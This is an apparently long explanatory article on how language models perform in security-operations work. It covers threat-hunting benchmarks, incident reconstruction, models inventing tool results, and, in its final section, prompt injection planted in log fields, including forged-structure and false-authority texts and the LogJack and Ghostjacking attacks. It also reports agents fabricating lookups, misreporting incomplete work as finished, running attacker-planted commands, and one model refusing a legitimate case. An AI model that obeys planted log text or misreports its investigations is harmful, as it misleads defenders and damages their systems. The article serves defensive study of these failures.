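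The benchmark uses 106 attack procedures from a public collection of recordings, each showing one procedure. A simulator combines the recordings into campaigns, shifts the times and changes identifying details such as machine names and addresses, so that a model can't simply recognise a recording from its training data. Each database has 75,000 to 135,000 records. The answer key comes from Sigma rules, which are search patterns that security teams share for spotting known kinds of attack.

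Chona and colleagues tested five models on 26 campaigns that covered 105 of the procedures. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, flagging 3.8 per cent of the malicious events on average. No model found all the malicious events in any run. To pass, a model had to reach at least 50 per cent recall on every MITRE ATT&CK tactic, which the researchers consider the minimum for unsupervised use in a SOC. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level on 5 of 13 tactics. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 didn't reach it on any.

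Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, then published results for 11 models from more than 880 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 again came first, finding 4.49 per cent of the events at an average cost of $17.98 per run. GPT-5 found 2.24 per cent for $1.07, and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44 per cent for $0.19. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.7 was also tested but didn't beat Opus 4.6. These results are from April 2026, so later models may do better.

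Simbian, whose founder and chief executive is Kumar, has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells AI agents for SOCs. The company concludes that a language model needs a "harness", meaning software that supplies information about the organisation, runs fixed searches and keeps the investigation on track, and it sells such software. It says it has reached 95 per cent accuracy for its customers with some of these techniques, but this can't be compared with the 3.8 per cent because accuracy normally counts harmless cases as well as attacks. In a SOC with 20 real attacks among 1,000 alerts, a program that dismissed every alert would be 98 per cent accurate.

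### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5 scored 0.562 on ExCyTIn-Bench but found 2.24 per cent of the events in Simbian's Cyber Defense Benchmark, so the choice of models doesn't explain the gap. The amount of data doesn't explain it either. Without one unusually large attack, the ExCyTIn-Bench databases average about 115,000 records, which is well within the range of Simbian's test. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the logs for all 44 days at once, about 14.3 million records, its score fell only from 0.260 to 0.248.

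A more likely explanation is how much an agent learns from the question. The question about the online shop names a machine, a script and a time, so the first query is almost obvious. Wu and colleagues note that their questions tend to include times, and they think this is why the larger database hurt performance so little. Someone searching the same logs without a question would first have to form a suspicion. Most of what an intruder does can also be innocent, since administrators run PowerShell, create accounts and copy large files too.

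The question also describes what the agent must find. An agent that needs the name of a program can ignore most of the email tables, recognise a plausible answer, and stop once it has one. But a hunter who has found the login and the script on WEB2 can't tell from those records whether there is more to find, such as FILE1.

Some models in Simbian's test treated the task as complete and stopped before using all 50 of their queries. Jacobs (2026), in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, reports that this often happened with mid-priced models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which levelled off at around 2 per cent. In a real incident, the analyst would receive a report that looked complete but omitted most of the intrusion.

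The lack of alerts probably accounts for a smaller part of the gap. GPT-4o lost only about a fifth of its score on ExCyTIn-Bench without the alert tables, though it was still given a question to answer.

Two other tests suggest that guidance helps models. In an earlier Simbian benchmark, models investigated alerts from 100 simulated attacks. Intelligent CIO Europe reports that the company found the models surprisingly capable, especially with a clear framework to follow. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) divided defenders' work into 30 tasks with a set order and nine ready-made modules. Models did better with this structure than when they planned the work themselves. Neither test directly measured how much a question helps, because neither gave models the same logs with and without one.

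### How much of the low figure comes from the scoring

The score of 3.8 per cent depends heavily on what counts as an event, because a few actions that each produce many events can dominate it. Suppose that sync.ps1 read 500 files in one minute and a Sigma rule matched every read. An analyst would cover this in one sentence of the report. An agent that flagged only the start of the script would have found one event out of 501, even though it had found the part that matters most.

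Simbian also published a second measure, on which Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. It detected an average of 46 per cent of the attack evidence for each tactic, ranging from 25 per cent for collection (gathering data to steal) to 63 per cent for resource development (preparing tools and infrastructure for an attack). This measure probably gives credit for finding some part of each attack procedure. If it counted single events, as the first does, the overall figure of 4.49 per cent could hardly be so far below the score for the worst tactic. Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore have found traces of many procedures while flagging very few of the individual records. GPT-5 did poorly on both measures, scoring only 0.17 on the second.

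Because the answer key is based on Sigma rules, an agent gets no credit for finding attacker activity that no rule matches. A program that ran the same rules over the logs should find nearly all the events in the answer key without a language model. Many security teams already run such rules, so they would want a model mainly to find attacks that the rules miss.

The requirement to give exact times probably lowers the models' scores less. The times are in the database, so an agent that has found the right record only has to copy the time from it. It would lose credit mainly when it summarised a series of events instead of listing each one.

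The limit of 50 queries doesn't seem to be the main cause either, at least for the models that stopped before reaching it. A single query can return many records, and on ExCyTIn-Bench most models gained little after about 15 steps. A higher limit might still have helped the models that used all 50 queries.

The low average matters less for detecting an intruder than for containing one. To detect an intruder, a team needs only one correct flag, and an average of 3.8 per cent doesn't show how often a model missed a campaign completely. To contain the intruder, the team has to find every affected machine. The scoring makes the models look worse than they are, but even on the more generous measure, the best model missed more than half of the attack evidence. A team that disconnected only the machines the model flagged could easily leave the intruder with access to others.

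### Objections to the benchmarks

The best-known criticism of such tests comes from *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security software vendor SentinelOne. It reviews ExCyTIn-Bench, two benchmarks from Meta, and CTIBench, a test of knowledge about threats. SentinelLABS mainly objects that all four test isolated tasks in which the right question has already been chosen, whereas analysts work through a queue of alerts, change direction as new evidence arrives and decide when to call in a colleague. It considers ExCyTIn-Bench the most realistic of the four but notes that even this benchmark does not require the agent to investigate an incident to its end. None of the tests measures how quickly a team detects or contains an attack.

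The results of the Cyber Defense Benchmark support this objection. Models that did fairly well when given a question did very badly without one, so a high score on ExCyTIn-Bench is weak evidence that a model can run an investigation alone. Microsoft has since built *CTI-REALM*, which tests a longer task. An agent reads threat reports, explores logs and writes detection rules, and the benchmark checks those rules against known attacks. This still covers only one part of a SOC's work. GreyNoise, a security company, launched an index of 46 models in November 2026, with attack forensics as one of three tasks, and observed then that most public security benchmarks still concentrated on attacking.

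SentinelLABS also calls ExCyTIn-Bench a "Microsoft snow globe", because it has one fictional company, clean logs and eight well-known attacks. Many real organisations use several cloud providers alongside their own servers, and some of their sensors don't work properly. Wu and colleagues reply in part that their method can move to Google's or Amazon's cloud, since it needs only alerts and a searchable store of logs. Microsoft has also announced versions built from a customer's own systems. Until someone publishes results from such systems, there is little evidence that the scores hold elsewhere. The Cyber Defense Benchmark has a similar limitation because all its logs come from Windows.

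Another complaint is that language models mark the answers, and often come from the same company as the models being tested. GPT-4o marks the answers in ExCyTIn-Bench. Wu and colleagues checked 163 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes. In 31 of these cases the agent had submitted no answer, so the check covers only 132 answers and could have missed an error rate of about 2 per cent. Marking is also easy, since it usually only requires comparing two short strings. Bias towards OpenAI's models can't have decided first place, since an Anthropic model holds it.

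The marking rules are a bigger concern than the use of GPT-4o to apply them. If the right answer is one address and the agent gives two, including the right one, GPT-4o marks it correct. The security experts whom Wu and colleagues consulted thought that narrowing the search to two addresses was useful, and it is useful to an analyst who checks both. But if software blocks both addresses automatically, blocking the wrong one could cut off a harmless service. The Cyber Defense Benchmark doesn't need a model as judge because it compares times directly, but the gaps in its rules still affect its scores.

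Models also wrote the questions. According to Microsoft's project page, OpenAI's o1 generated the ones used for the published results. Microsoft strongly recommends generating new questions with the latest models before training on the benchmark, to reduce noise and bias. Some questions may therefore be faulty, in which case even a perfect investigator would score below 1. Wu and colleagues think models are unlikely to have seen the test during training because it is new, but the questions and answers are public, so that argument gets weaker with each new model.

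Newer ExCyTIn-Bench results weaken SentinelLABS's conclusion that general reasoning skill doesn't carry over to security work. SentinelLABS relied on the benchmark's first results, in which the best score was 0.368. Newer general-purpose models have raised the best score to 0.606, and Microsoft found that GPT-5's score dropped by nearly 19 per cent at lower reasoning settings.

More reasoning doesn't help with every task, however. In *Choose your fighter*, Bianco (2026) tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting at Talos, Cisco's security research group. Each had to search the same 80,054 log records and judge whether they were real or artificial. More reasoning often cost more without improving the result, and sometimes made it worse. The task didn't involve finding an attack, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models hunt for threats.

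Bianco's experiment is relevant to SentinelLABS's complaint that ExCyTIn-Bench reports no measure of uncertainty. He ran each combination five times, with four reviewers per round, each given different instructions, and found that some combinations that usually scored well had an occasional weak run. An average can hide these weak runs, which matter because a SOC usually investigates an incident only once. A team choosing a model should therefore test it several times on the same logs and look at the worst run as well as the average.

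## Reconstructing whole incidents: completeness and invented findings

An analyst reporting on the break-in at the online shop has to say which events belonged to the attack, in what order they happened, which ones led to others, and how far the damage went. If the report leaves out a program the intruder scheduled on FILE1, the intruder can return after the clean-up.

Ordinary software can merge the logs of several machines and sort the entries by time, but the times may be false. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, staged an attack in which the intruder forged the date on a cryptocurrency-mining program to mislead anyone rebuilding the timeline.

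Establishing causal links takes more evidence than timestamps, such as the logon ID that the login and the script on WEB2 share. Assessing the damage includes determining whether the attack succeeded. *CFA-Bench* (De Santis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on this question using 20 staged attacks on network services, five of which failed. A model that always answered that the attack succeeded would be right 75 per cent of the time without reading any evidence.

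Researchers have tried for several years to automate incident reconstruction with language models. In *GenDFIR*, Loumachi, Ghanem and Ferrag (2024) argued that existing timeline tools often line up timestamps without explaining what the events mean. Their system retrieved events from a prepared document and used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to explain them as a timeline. They tested it on synthetic incidents. Later systems also retrieve evidence before a model writes the account, but they use larger models and more realistic logs.

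### From log entries to an attack sequence

Cadet and colleagues built a retrieval system that runs a library of prewritten searches and gives a model the most relevant summaries of the hits. Each search covers one kind of activity and has a MITRE ATT&CK label. For attacks on a Windows network, the searches look for events such as certificate requests, new accounts and newly installed services. The model also receives a short description of the network and is instructed to give specific evidence or state that the data doesn't contain the answer.

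Cadet and colleagues first tested the system on four malware infections. They asked five questions about each: the infected machine's address, its name, its user's account, the website behind the infection and the attacker's control servers. The table gives recall in per cent:

| Model | Fake Authenticator | NetSupport RAT | Koi Stealer | IcedID | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
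| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 95 |
| Cisco Foundation-Sec-8B | 100 | 90 | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 75 |

More evidence didn't correct every mistake. In the Fake Authenticator case, GPT-5.2 reported the machine's own account as the user's account, whether it received one summary or eleven. In the IcedID case, all four GPT models named the control servers' domains but missed the address where the infection had started. A company that relied on their answers could clean the machine without learning how the malware got in.

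The cases come from public exercises with published solutions, so the models might have seen the answers in training. That probably doesn't explain the high scores, because when Cadet and colleagues also tested models without retrieval, including Claude and DeepSeek, the models missed the attacker's servers in the Fake Authenticator case.

An answer with a perfect score can also contain false statements. In one answer about that case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the infected machine had set off eight serious alerts. In another, it wrote that the machine had set off six of eight serious alerts, and the alert summary that Cadet and colleagues print also gives six. The first answer still counted as correct because it named the right machine.

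None of the five questions is about the order of events. To study that, Cadet and colleagues used logs from an exercise in which one team attacked a Windows network and another defended it. The system examined the logs in periods of about five minutes, and Llama 3.1 described what the attacker had done in each. Over three periods, it reported 22 of 26 attack steps and no false ones. Average recall per period was 82 per cent.

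One causal link in the sequence was not visible in any single entry. The attacker requested a digital certificate and wrote "Administrator" in a field for alternative names. The network then issued the certificate with an ordinary user as its subject. The request and the issuance were in separate summaries, and either could have been legitimate. Llama detected the mismatch between the names and linked the certificate to a later login as Administrator.

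This result is impressive, but it is one example. The score measures only how many steps the model found, not their order or the links between them. The test was also easier than a new incident would be, because the searches already suited these kinds of attack. The nine searches produced only nine summaries, so the model received all of them and retrieval could not miss any.

The model also proposed defences, including on average 80 per cent of the measures the defending team took in each window. But it sometimes recommended disabling the Administrator account, which Cadet and colleagues consider unworkable. They want a person to review such advice before anyone acts on it.

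### How much of an incident the agents find

An agent can recognise an attack and still learn very little about it. *SIR-Bench* tests for this by separating facts already in the alert from facts the agent can find only by searching. Researchers at Amazon Web Services replayed 129 patterns from past incidents, with variations, in controlled cloud accounts, which produced 475 attacks and 319 false alarms. Security engineers then listed the findings expected from a thorough investigation of each case.

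When the researchers tested their own agent, it recognised 97.1 per cent of the attacks and dismissed 73.4 per cent of the false alarms. The evaluation assumes that nothing happened unless the agent presents concrete evidence beyond the alert, so repeating the alert earns no credit. Despite its high detection rate, the agent found only 41.9 per cent of the facts that required a search.

Even that figure may be too high, because some totals in *SIR-Bench* don't match its breakdown by attack type. Weighted by the number of cases, the breakdown gives about 34 per cent of the facts found and 69 per cent of false alarms dismissed. The detection rate of 97.1 per cent does match the breakdown. The paper also reports more cases with at least five new findings than with at least three, which is impossible.

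The method of matching findings is another weakness. A program compares the wording of each expected finding with the agent's report and accepts a match if the score is above 0.42, where 1 means identical wording. If the expected finding is "the backup account logged in to WEB2 from 203.0.113.45" and the agent writes FILE1 instead of WEB2, eight of the nine words still match in order. The score is about 0.89, even though the agent named the wrong machine. The researchers chose the threshold to fit human judgments and reached 91.3 per cent agreement, so such errors may be uncommon in their data.

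Missing logs limited the agent too. It worked from CloudTrail, Amazon's record of actions in a cloud account. CloudTrail doesn't show programs running inside a machine, so a better model couldn't have recovered those events from it. When the attacker ran a malicious file, the agent found only 18 per cent of the expected facts and dismissed fewer than half of the false alarms.

#### Compromised servers

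Wang and colleagues gave agents much more to examine. They attacked ten cloud servers and copied each server's disk afterwards. An agent received the copy, the alerts and the results of routine security scans, and had to write reports on the intrusion and a plan for repairing the damage. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the attacker's actions set off alerts, so an agent could find traces of the rest only by searching the disk.

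The researchers divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints. A model can earn three detection points at each: for finding the problem, citing specific evidence and connecting it to the right cause. It can earn two more for a correct and complete repair. These are results for six of the 23 models, as a percentage of the available points:

| Model | Detection | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0 | 65.7 |
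| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0 | 54.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8 | 31.5 |

No model found everything and planned a complete repair in any of the ten cases. Claude Opus 4.7's first place in detection is doubtful because its average leaves out a case involving a self-spreading program, which it refused on every attempt. If the refusals counted as zero, its detection score would fall to 71.1, behind several other models.

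The models were good at following alerts but much worse at finding what the alerts didn't mention. On average, they earned 75.4 per cent of the detection points for malicious programs, files and addresses, but 58.8 per cent of those for persistence. In one case, the attacker added a login key and a command that ran whenever someone logged in. Only the GPT models found these, although Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher overall score than any GPT model.

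The repair plans often stopped after the obvious first step. A plan might include removing the mining program but omit replacing the stolen passwords or checking that the company's own service still worked. Such a clean-up would not keep out an intruder who had left a second way in.

One older tool, a commercial scanner that compares disk contents with known patterns, earned only 2.1 per cent of the detection points for persistence. An agent's report can therefore be much better than the scanner's and still be too incomplete to justify closing an incident.

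Language models graded the reports, but this probably didn't distort the results much. Wang and colleagues averaged the grades of three models from different companies, and a security expert's grades on a sample of 60 checkpoints were very close to the models'. The bigger limitation is that each case covers only one server's disk, so the test doesn't measure how well an agent traces an intruder through a network.

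### Small error rates in a long chain

Suppose that a reconstruction has 20 links and that a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole chain is right is:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

Nearly two-thirds of reports would contain at least one mistake. The model would have to get each link right about 99.5 per cent of the time for nine reports in ten to be entirely correct.

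Real errors are rarely independent. If a model misidentifies the first infected machine, it may also get the rest of the chain wrong. When errors cluster like this, more reports are entirely correct, but the bad ones are worse. In the extreme case, 95 per cent of the reports would be perfect and 5 per cent wrong throughout, which still averages one wrong link per report.

SIABench, the benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, has 25 incidents with 229 questions, about nine per incident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, answering an average of 81.7 per cent of an incident's questions correctly, but it got every question right in only eight incidents. GPT-5 averaged 80.7 per cent and fully solved five.

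With nine questions per incident and independent errors, an accuracy of 81.7 per cent would give about four fully solved incidents. Claude solved twice as many, so its errors were probably concentrated in certain incidents. Some incidents were harder than others, and on the most difficult memory analysis Claude answered only a third of the questions correctly. Questions also depended on each other, so a model that failed to extract a malicious PDF from network traffic couldn't answer later questions about its contents.

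A count of correct links gives every mistake the same weight, even though some links matter more than others. A report that puts the script on WEB2 a few seconds too early is still useful, but one that names the wrong entry point may lead the company to repair the wrong system.

### Invented findings

Some mistakes are harder to notice than omissions because they look like the results of an investigation. Elastic, which sells security software, looked for such mistakes by recording what models did as well as what they wrote. It staged an intrusion and gave each model the same 21 tasks and the same tools, including a lookup on VirusTotal, which checks files against many antivirus programs.

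The supposedly malicious file carried the fingerprint of a harmless test file that antivirus programs flag by design, so a lookup would always identify it as malicious. Some models gave a verdict without running the lookup. A test that checked only the final answer would still mark a guess of "malicious" as correct. In a real case, skipping the lookup could lead a model to declare an intruder's program harmless.

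Under Elastic's grading rule, an answer without the necessary tool calls can still earn up to 6 points out of 10, although Elastic summarizes the rule as "No tool call, no credit".

Models also invent values. In the same test, some models made up a risk score for a user or machine instead of calling the tool that returns the real one. An invented time or address in a report is even harder to spot. An invented "02:17:40" looks as credible as a real "02:14:07", and only a search of the logs shows that nothing happened on WEB2 at 02:17:40.

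A report can also connect real events without evidence. "The intruder used the upload page to steal the backup password" is a plausible account of the break-in at the shop, but no record supports it. In a separate test, Elastic gave models about 95 alerts from eight unrelated intrusions. Weaker models missed some intrusions, merged others into a single account or split one attack into several.

A report that doesn't mention missing logs can mislead readers in much the same way. In one of the cases that Wang and colleagues staged, the attacker cleared the login record. The statement "no other suspicious logins found" would be literally true there, but readers would take it to mean that no such logins happened. The report should state that the login record was missing.

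#### How often it happens

Few of these tests measure invented findings separately. Elastic combines answer quality and tool use in one grade. Wang and colleagues give no detection points for a checkpoint if the model invents evidence for it, but they also give none if the model finds nothing. Readers can't calculate a rate of fabricated findings from either score.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* comes closer because it separates wrong answers from cases where the model gave up or ran out of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 11.5 per cent of all questions wrongly, and GPT-5 14.9 per cent. Of the questions each model answered, Claude got about one in eight wrong and GPT-5 about one in six.

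Most of these errors may be misreadings of real evidence. The researchers list invention among the three main reasons for failure for o3-mini and the two smaller Llama models, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. At most 11.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers can have been both invented and wrong. That limit doesn't cover invented details in the reasoning behind correct answers, such as Claude Sonnet 4's eight alerts.

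The best result comes from the attack-sequence test by Cadet and colleagues, in which all 22 reported steps were real. But the sample is small, and a model that invented one step in eight would still have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving the same result.

### Why models invent findings

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. In investigation reports, a sentence about checking a file on VirusTotal is usually followed by a verdict, so the model can produce a verdict whether or not the check took place. A reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether the model copied a value from a log or generated a plausible one.

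The wording of a question can encourage a false answer. Asking a model which address scanned the network implies that one did. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* rewrote such questions to ask first whether there was any evidence of scanning, and analysts can do the same when they question a model about a real incident.

When a command returns an error, the model has to try something else, report that it found no answer, or guess, so failed steps can also lead to invented findings. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8 per cent of the questions and answered 19.2 per cent wrongly. The reasoning model o3-mini gave up on fewer than 1 per cent but answered 58.1 per cent wrongly. A model that always gives an answer may look more capable in a demonstration, but "not found" is more useful to an analyst than a wrong answer.

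In long investigations, agents often condense tool output to fit the context window. In the SIABench tests, this greatly helped older models, which otherwise ran out of space in the window. But an agent working from its own summary no longer sees the original log lines, so if the summary gives a wrong time, later steps can repeat it as fact.

Scores based only on recall also reward guessing, because including a doubtful address never lowers the score. Developers who choose or train models by such scores could end up with models that report too much.

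### Checking a report against the records

The most direct safeguard is to require a log entry for every claim:

```
Claim:   The backup account logged in to WEB2 at 02:14:07.
Source:  WEB2 login log
Entry:   02:14:07 WEB2 LOGIN ok account=backup logon_id=0x5c31d2 source=203.0.113.45
```

A simple program can then confirm that the cited entry exists in the original log and contains the same account, machine and time. This catches invented events and miscopied values without another language model. But the citation has to be specific. The system that Cadet and colleagues built names the file that holds a summary, and one summary can cover hundreds of entries, so an analyst who wants to see the original lines has to search for them again.

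The software that runs the agent should record every lookup and search the agent makes, with the inputs and results. Elastic does this in its tests. If a report mentions a VirusTotal verdict but the record contains no VirusTotal lookup, the verdict is unsupported. The model must not write this record itself, because it could invent a lookup as easily as a result.

A model can make a genuine tool call and still misreport the result. Running the query again and comparing the answer with the report would show, for example, whether a machine set off six alerts or eight. The team has to keep the original logs for this, because a repeated query is useless once the data has expired.

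Running the same query again will repeat any errors in its results. For example, if a parser has put an address in the wrong field, every search of the address field will miss it. A text search of the original log would find the entry, so important negative results are worth checking with a different method.

Such checks can make a long chain much more likely to be correct. If they catch four out of five wrong links in the earlier example and the team corrects them, the error rate per link falls from 5 to 1 per cent. The chance that all 20 links are right then rises from 36 to about 82 per cent, again assuming independent errors.

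#### What a valid citation leaves open

A citation can be accurate without supporting the conclusion. For example, a claim that the intruder stole the backup password through the upload page could cite the log entries for the upload and the login. A program that compares the cited values with the log would approve the claim because both entries exist and their times are correct. Someone has to read the entries to judge whether they would look different if the claim were false.

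The entry may also be misleading, since an intruder can supply false values. A forged file date passes every check that compares the report with the disk, because the false date is on the disk. An investigator needs a second source that the intruder couldn't alter, such as a copy of the logs on another machine.

No single log entry can show that something didn't happen. To support "the intruder reached no other machines", a report would have to list the searches that were run, the machines and period they covered, and any logs that were missing. If half of the company's machines keep no connection records, the claim can cover only the machines that do.

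Citations also don't help when the agent never looked for the evidence. Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by giving agents written routines from an experienced incident-response team. The routines described how to investigate and plan repairs but contained no answers to the test cases. With them, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score for persistence rose from 68 to 88 per cent. GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points in one case and 11 in another, probably because the attackers had left traces outside the categories listed in the routines and the model stopped searching at the end of the list.

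## Instructions planted in logs: experiments, defences and cases in the wild

The tests described so far measure mistakes that models make on their own. An intruder can also cause mistakes deliberately by planting an instruction in a log field that outsiders fill in, such as the browser name or the requested web address. When an analyst later asks a model about the log, the model receives the instruction as part of the evidence.

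Developers train models to prioritize the people who operate them, but a model still receives the analyst's question and the log entries as one sequence of text. A planted instruction works when the model treats evidence as an order, or as a conclusion that someone else has already checked.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that such text is unusually easy to deliver. In other kinds of indirect prompt injection, the attacker must place text on a web page or in a document and hope that the victim's model opens it. Security systems record attacks by design, so a single request can carry both the attempted break-in and the text that hides it. The attacker doesn't need an account, because failed logins are also logged.

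LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* shows how planted instructions can distort an incident reconstruction. A consultant at the company, which sells security services, planted them in a browser name, a web address, the username in a failed remote login, and the username and domain in a failed Windows login. In each example, the model's summary replaced the source address with a false one without mentioning the change. In the Windows example, it also named a payroll computer as the source, which would send an analyst to the wrong machine. Windows recorded all 120 characters he tried in each field, although he had expected a 20-character limit for the username.

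The log still contained the true address every time, so checking the report against the entries it cites would catch the change.

### How far the text gets

Text planted in a log may never reach a model, because a parser may cut off a long field or a retrieval system may pass over the entry. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, from the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026, traces planted text through a large company's systems. It lists the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a working SIEM, then tests whether text in each field reaches and steers the agents that use the SIEM. Seymour distinguishes four things an attacker can do this way, which are to suppress an alert, start a decoy investigation, make the analysis fail altogether, or trigger a tool call of the attacker's choosing.

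Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* measured how retrieval affects these attacks. The group built a log summariser, ran it on five small open models, and hid text in a browser name. An attack counted as successful if the summary listed the attacker's email address as the incident contact. When the system held ten log entries, one of them planted, attacks succeeded in 60.4 per cent of runs. With 50 entries, the planted entry still reached the model every time, but the attack never succeeded. With 100, retrieval never selected the planted entry.

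The planted instructions succeeded in 16.1 per cent of all 2,250 runs. The failures include runs in which the model never saw the instructions as well as runs in which it resisted them. A team cannot count on harmless entries to dilute a planted one, because analysts usually narrow a search to the few most suspicious entries before they ask for a summary, and an intruder's entries are likely to be among them.

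### Four kinds of planted text

Pandey and Bhujang compared four kinds of planted text on GPT-4o mini, a small, now old model. A direct override is a command to ignore the model's instructions. A false claim of authority is a fake note from the security team approving the entry. Forged structure imitates the end of the log data and adds what looks like a finished verdict. Disguised text imitates encoded or machine-generated content.

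Each test condition used 200 artificial log entries, 120 of them malicious, with text planted in one field of every malicious entry. The model had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The planted text counted as successful if the model classified a malicious entry as harmless, omitted or played down the attack in its summary, or advised against acting.

They tried each combination without a defence and with three defences. One marked every field with labels and told the model that field contents were untrusted data. Another added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The third used the same marking without the filter, but forced the output into a fixed form, such as one of three labels. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of the two kinds of text that worked best:

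| Task | Planted text | No defence | Marking | Marking and filter | Marking and fixed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | False authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Classification | Forged structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary | False authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Recommendation | Forged structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

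Direct overrides never changed a classification and succeeded at most 15 per cent of the time in the other tasks. Disguised text never worked. The model recognised every malicious entry that contained it, so the failures in the table must come mostly from the planted text and not from attacks that were too hard to spot.

False claims of authority caused the undefended classifier to miss 82 of 120 malicious entries. Forged structure spoiled 96 per cent of undefended summaries, and in one example the model described an obvious attack on a database as routine traffic. Pandey and Bhujang report that spoiled summaries rarely contain an explicit verdict of "benign", so a monitor that searches for that word would miss nearly all of them. However, the example they print does contain it.

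Averaged over all attacks and tasks, the attacks' success rate was 26.6 per cent without a defence, 17.3 per cent with marking, 13.2 per cent with the filter and 11.8 per cent with the fixed form. These averages understate the risk in every case, because half of the attacks hardly ever work and a competent attacker wouldn't use them. If the attacker picks the most effective text for each task, the average success rate is about 68 per cent without a defence, 43 per cent with marking, 26 per cent with the filter and 30 per cent with the fixed form.

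Earlier research was a poor guide to which attacks work. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from previously published results, and it predicted that direct overrides, which tell the model to ignore previous instructions, would succeed 92 per cent of the time against the undefended classifier. A team that tests its tools only with direct overrides could therefore wrongly conclude that the tools are safe.

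### Agents that can run commands

An agent misled by planted text may damage the systems it looks after, rather than just give a wrong label as a classifier would. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs and error reports and run commands to fix the problems they find. Shah wrote 32 planted texts and 10 harmless controls and gave each to eight models five times. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect.

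The table shows the percentage of runs in which a model's first dangerous command exactly copied the planted one, in which it tried any dangerous command, and in which it noticed the planted text. The last column covers runs in which the model was told to report its findings and not to fix anything.

| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Noticed the text | Planted command when told not to act |
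|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 8.8 | 0.6 |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6 | 57.5 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 21.3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 80.0 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 19.4 | 71.9 | 0 |

The most effective texts looked like routine repair notes. In all five runs, GPT-4o followed a text that cited an invented company procedure but resisted one that openly tried to override its instructions. Devstral justified running a planted command by stating that the logs documented the solution.

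Some models detected planted text and still did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one planted text as suspicious and removed the part of its command that would have sent data to the attacker, but ran the rest, which changed a setting on a production system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but in 19.4 per cent of runs it tried a different dangerous command. It tried none on the harmless controls, so the planted texts probably influenced it.

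In the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 tried dangerous commands in 15.6 per cent of runs with planted text and 18 per cent of runs without it, which weakens the suspicion that it was following the planted instructions. An agent that runs whatever commands it finds in a log is dangerous even without an attack. Llama's rate on the harmless controls was 44 per cent.

#### Attackers who adapt

Claude Sonnet 4.6, despite its score of zero, was vulnerable to a different attack. In August 2026, researchers from Tenet, which sells protection against rogue agents, demonstrated a technique they call Ghostjacking. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports a 90 per cent success rate against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the same model.

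The attack began with a web request that a Cloudflare firewall blocked and recorded word for word. When someone asked an agent to review the blocked request, the agent changed the victim's settings to send its web traffic to the attacker, then reported the problem as solved.

Shah used a fixed set of texts, while Tenet adapted its text to the target. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the researchers had another AI agent write the attack, and each refusal by the target revealed wording that it would accept. The 90 per cent figure comes from only ten laboratory attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. A good score on a published set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can practise on it.

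*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* reports a similar lesson from agents that run computer systems. It describes an automated tool that needs no prior knowledge of its target. The tool explores a system and sends requests that cause errors, filling the system's records with plausible but false explanations of faults. Dario Pasquini, who worked on the research, told The CyberWire's *Research Saturday* (2025) that standard override wording almost never worked, so the team began to tailor its texts.

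### Newer models

In *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) tested more recent models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-32B. They planted text in alerts, logs, support tickets, retrieved documents and the agent's memory, with 64 attacked cases for each model and task. Some attacks used open commands, and others spread the text over several pieces of evidence.

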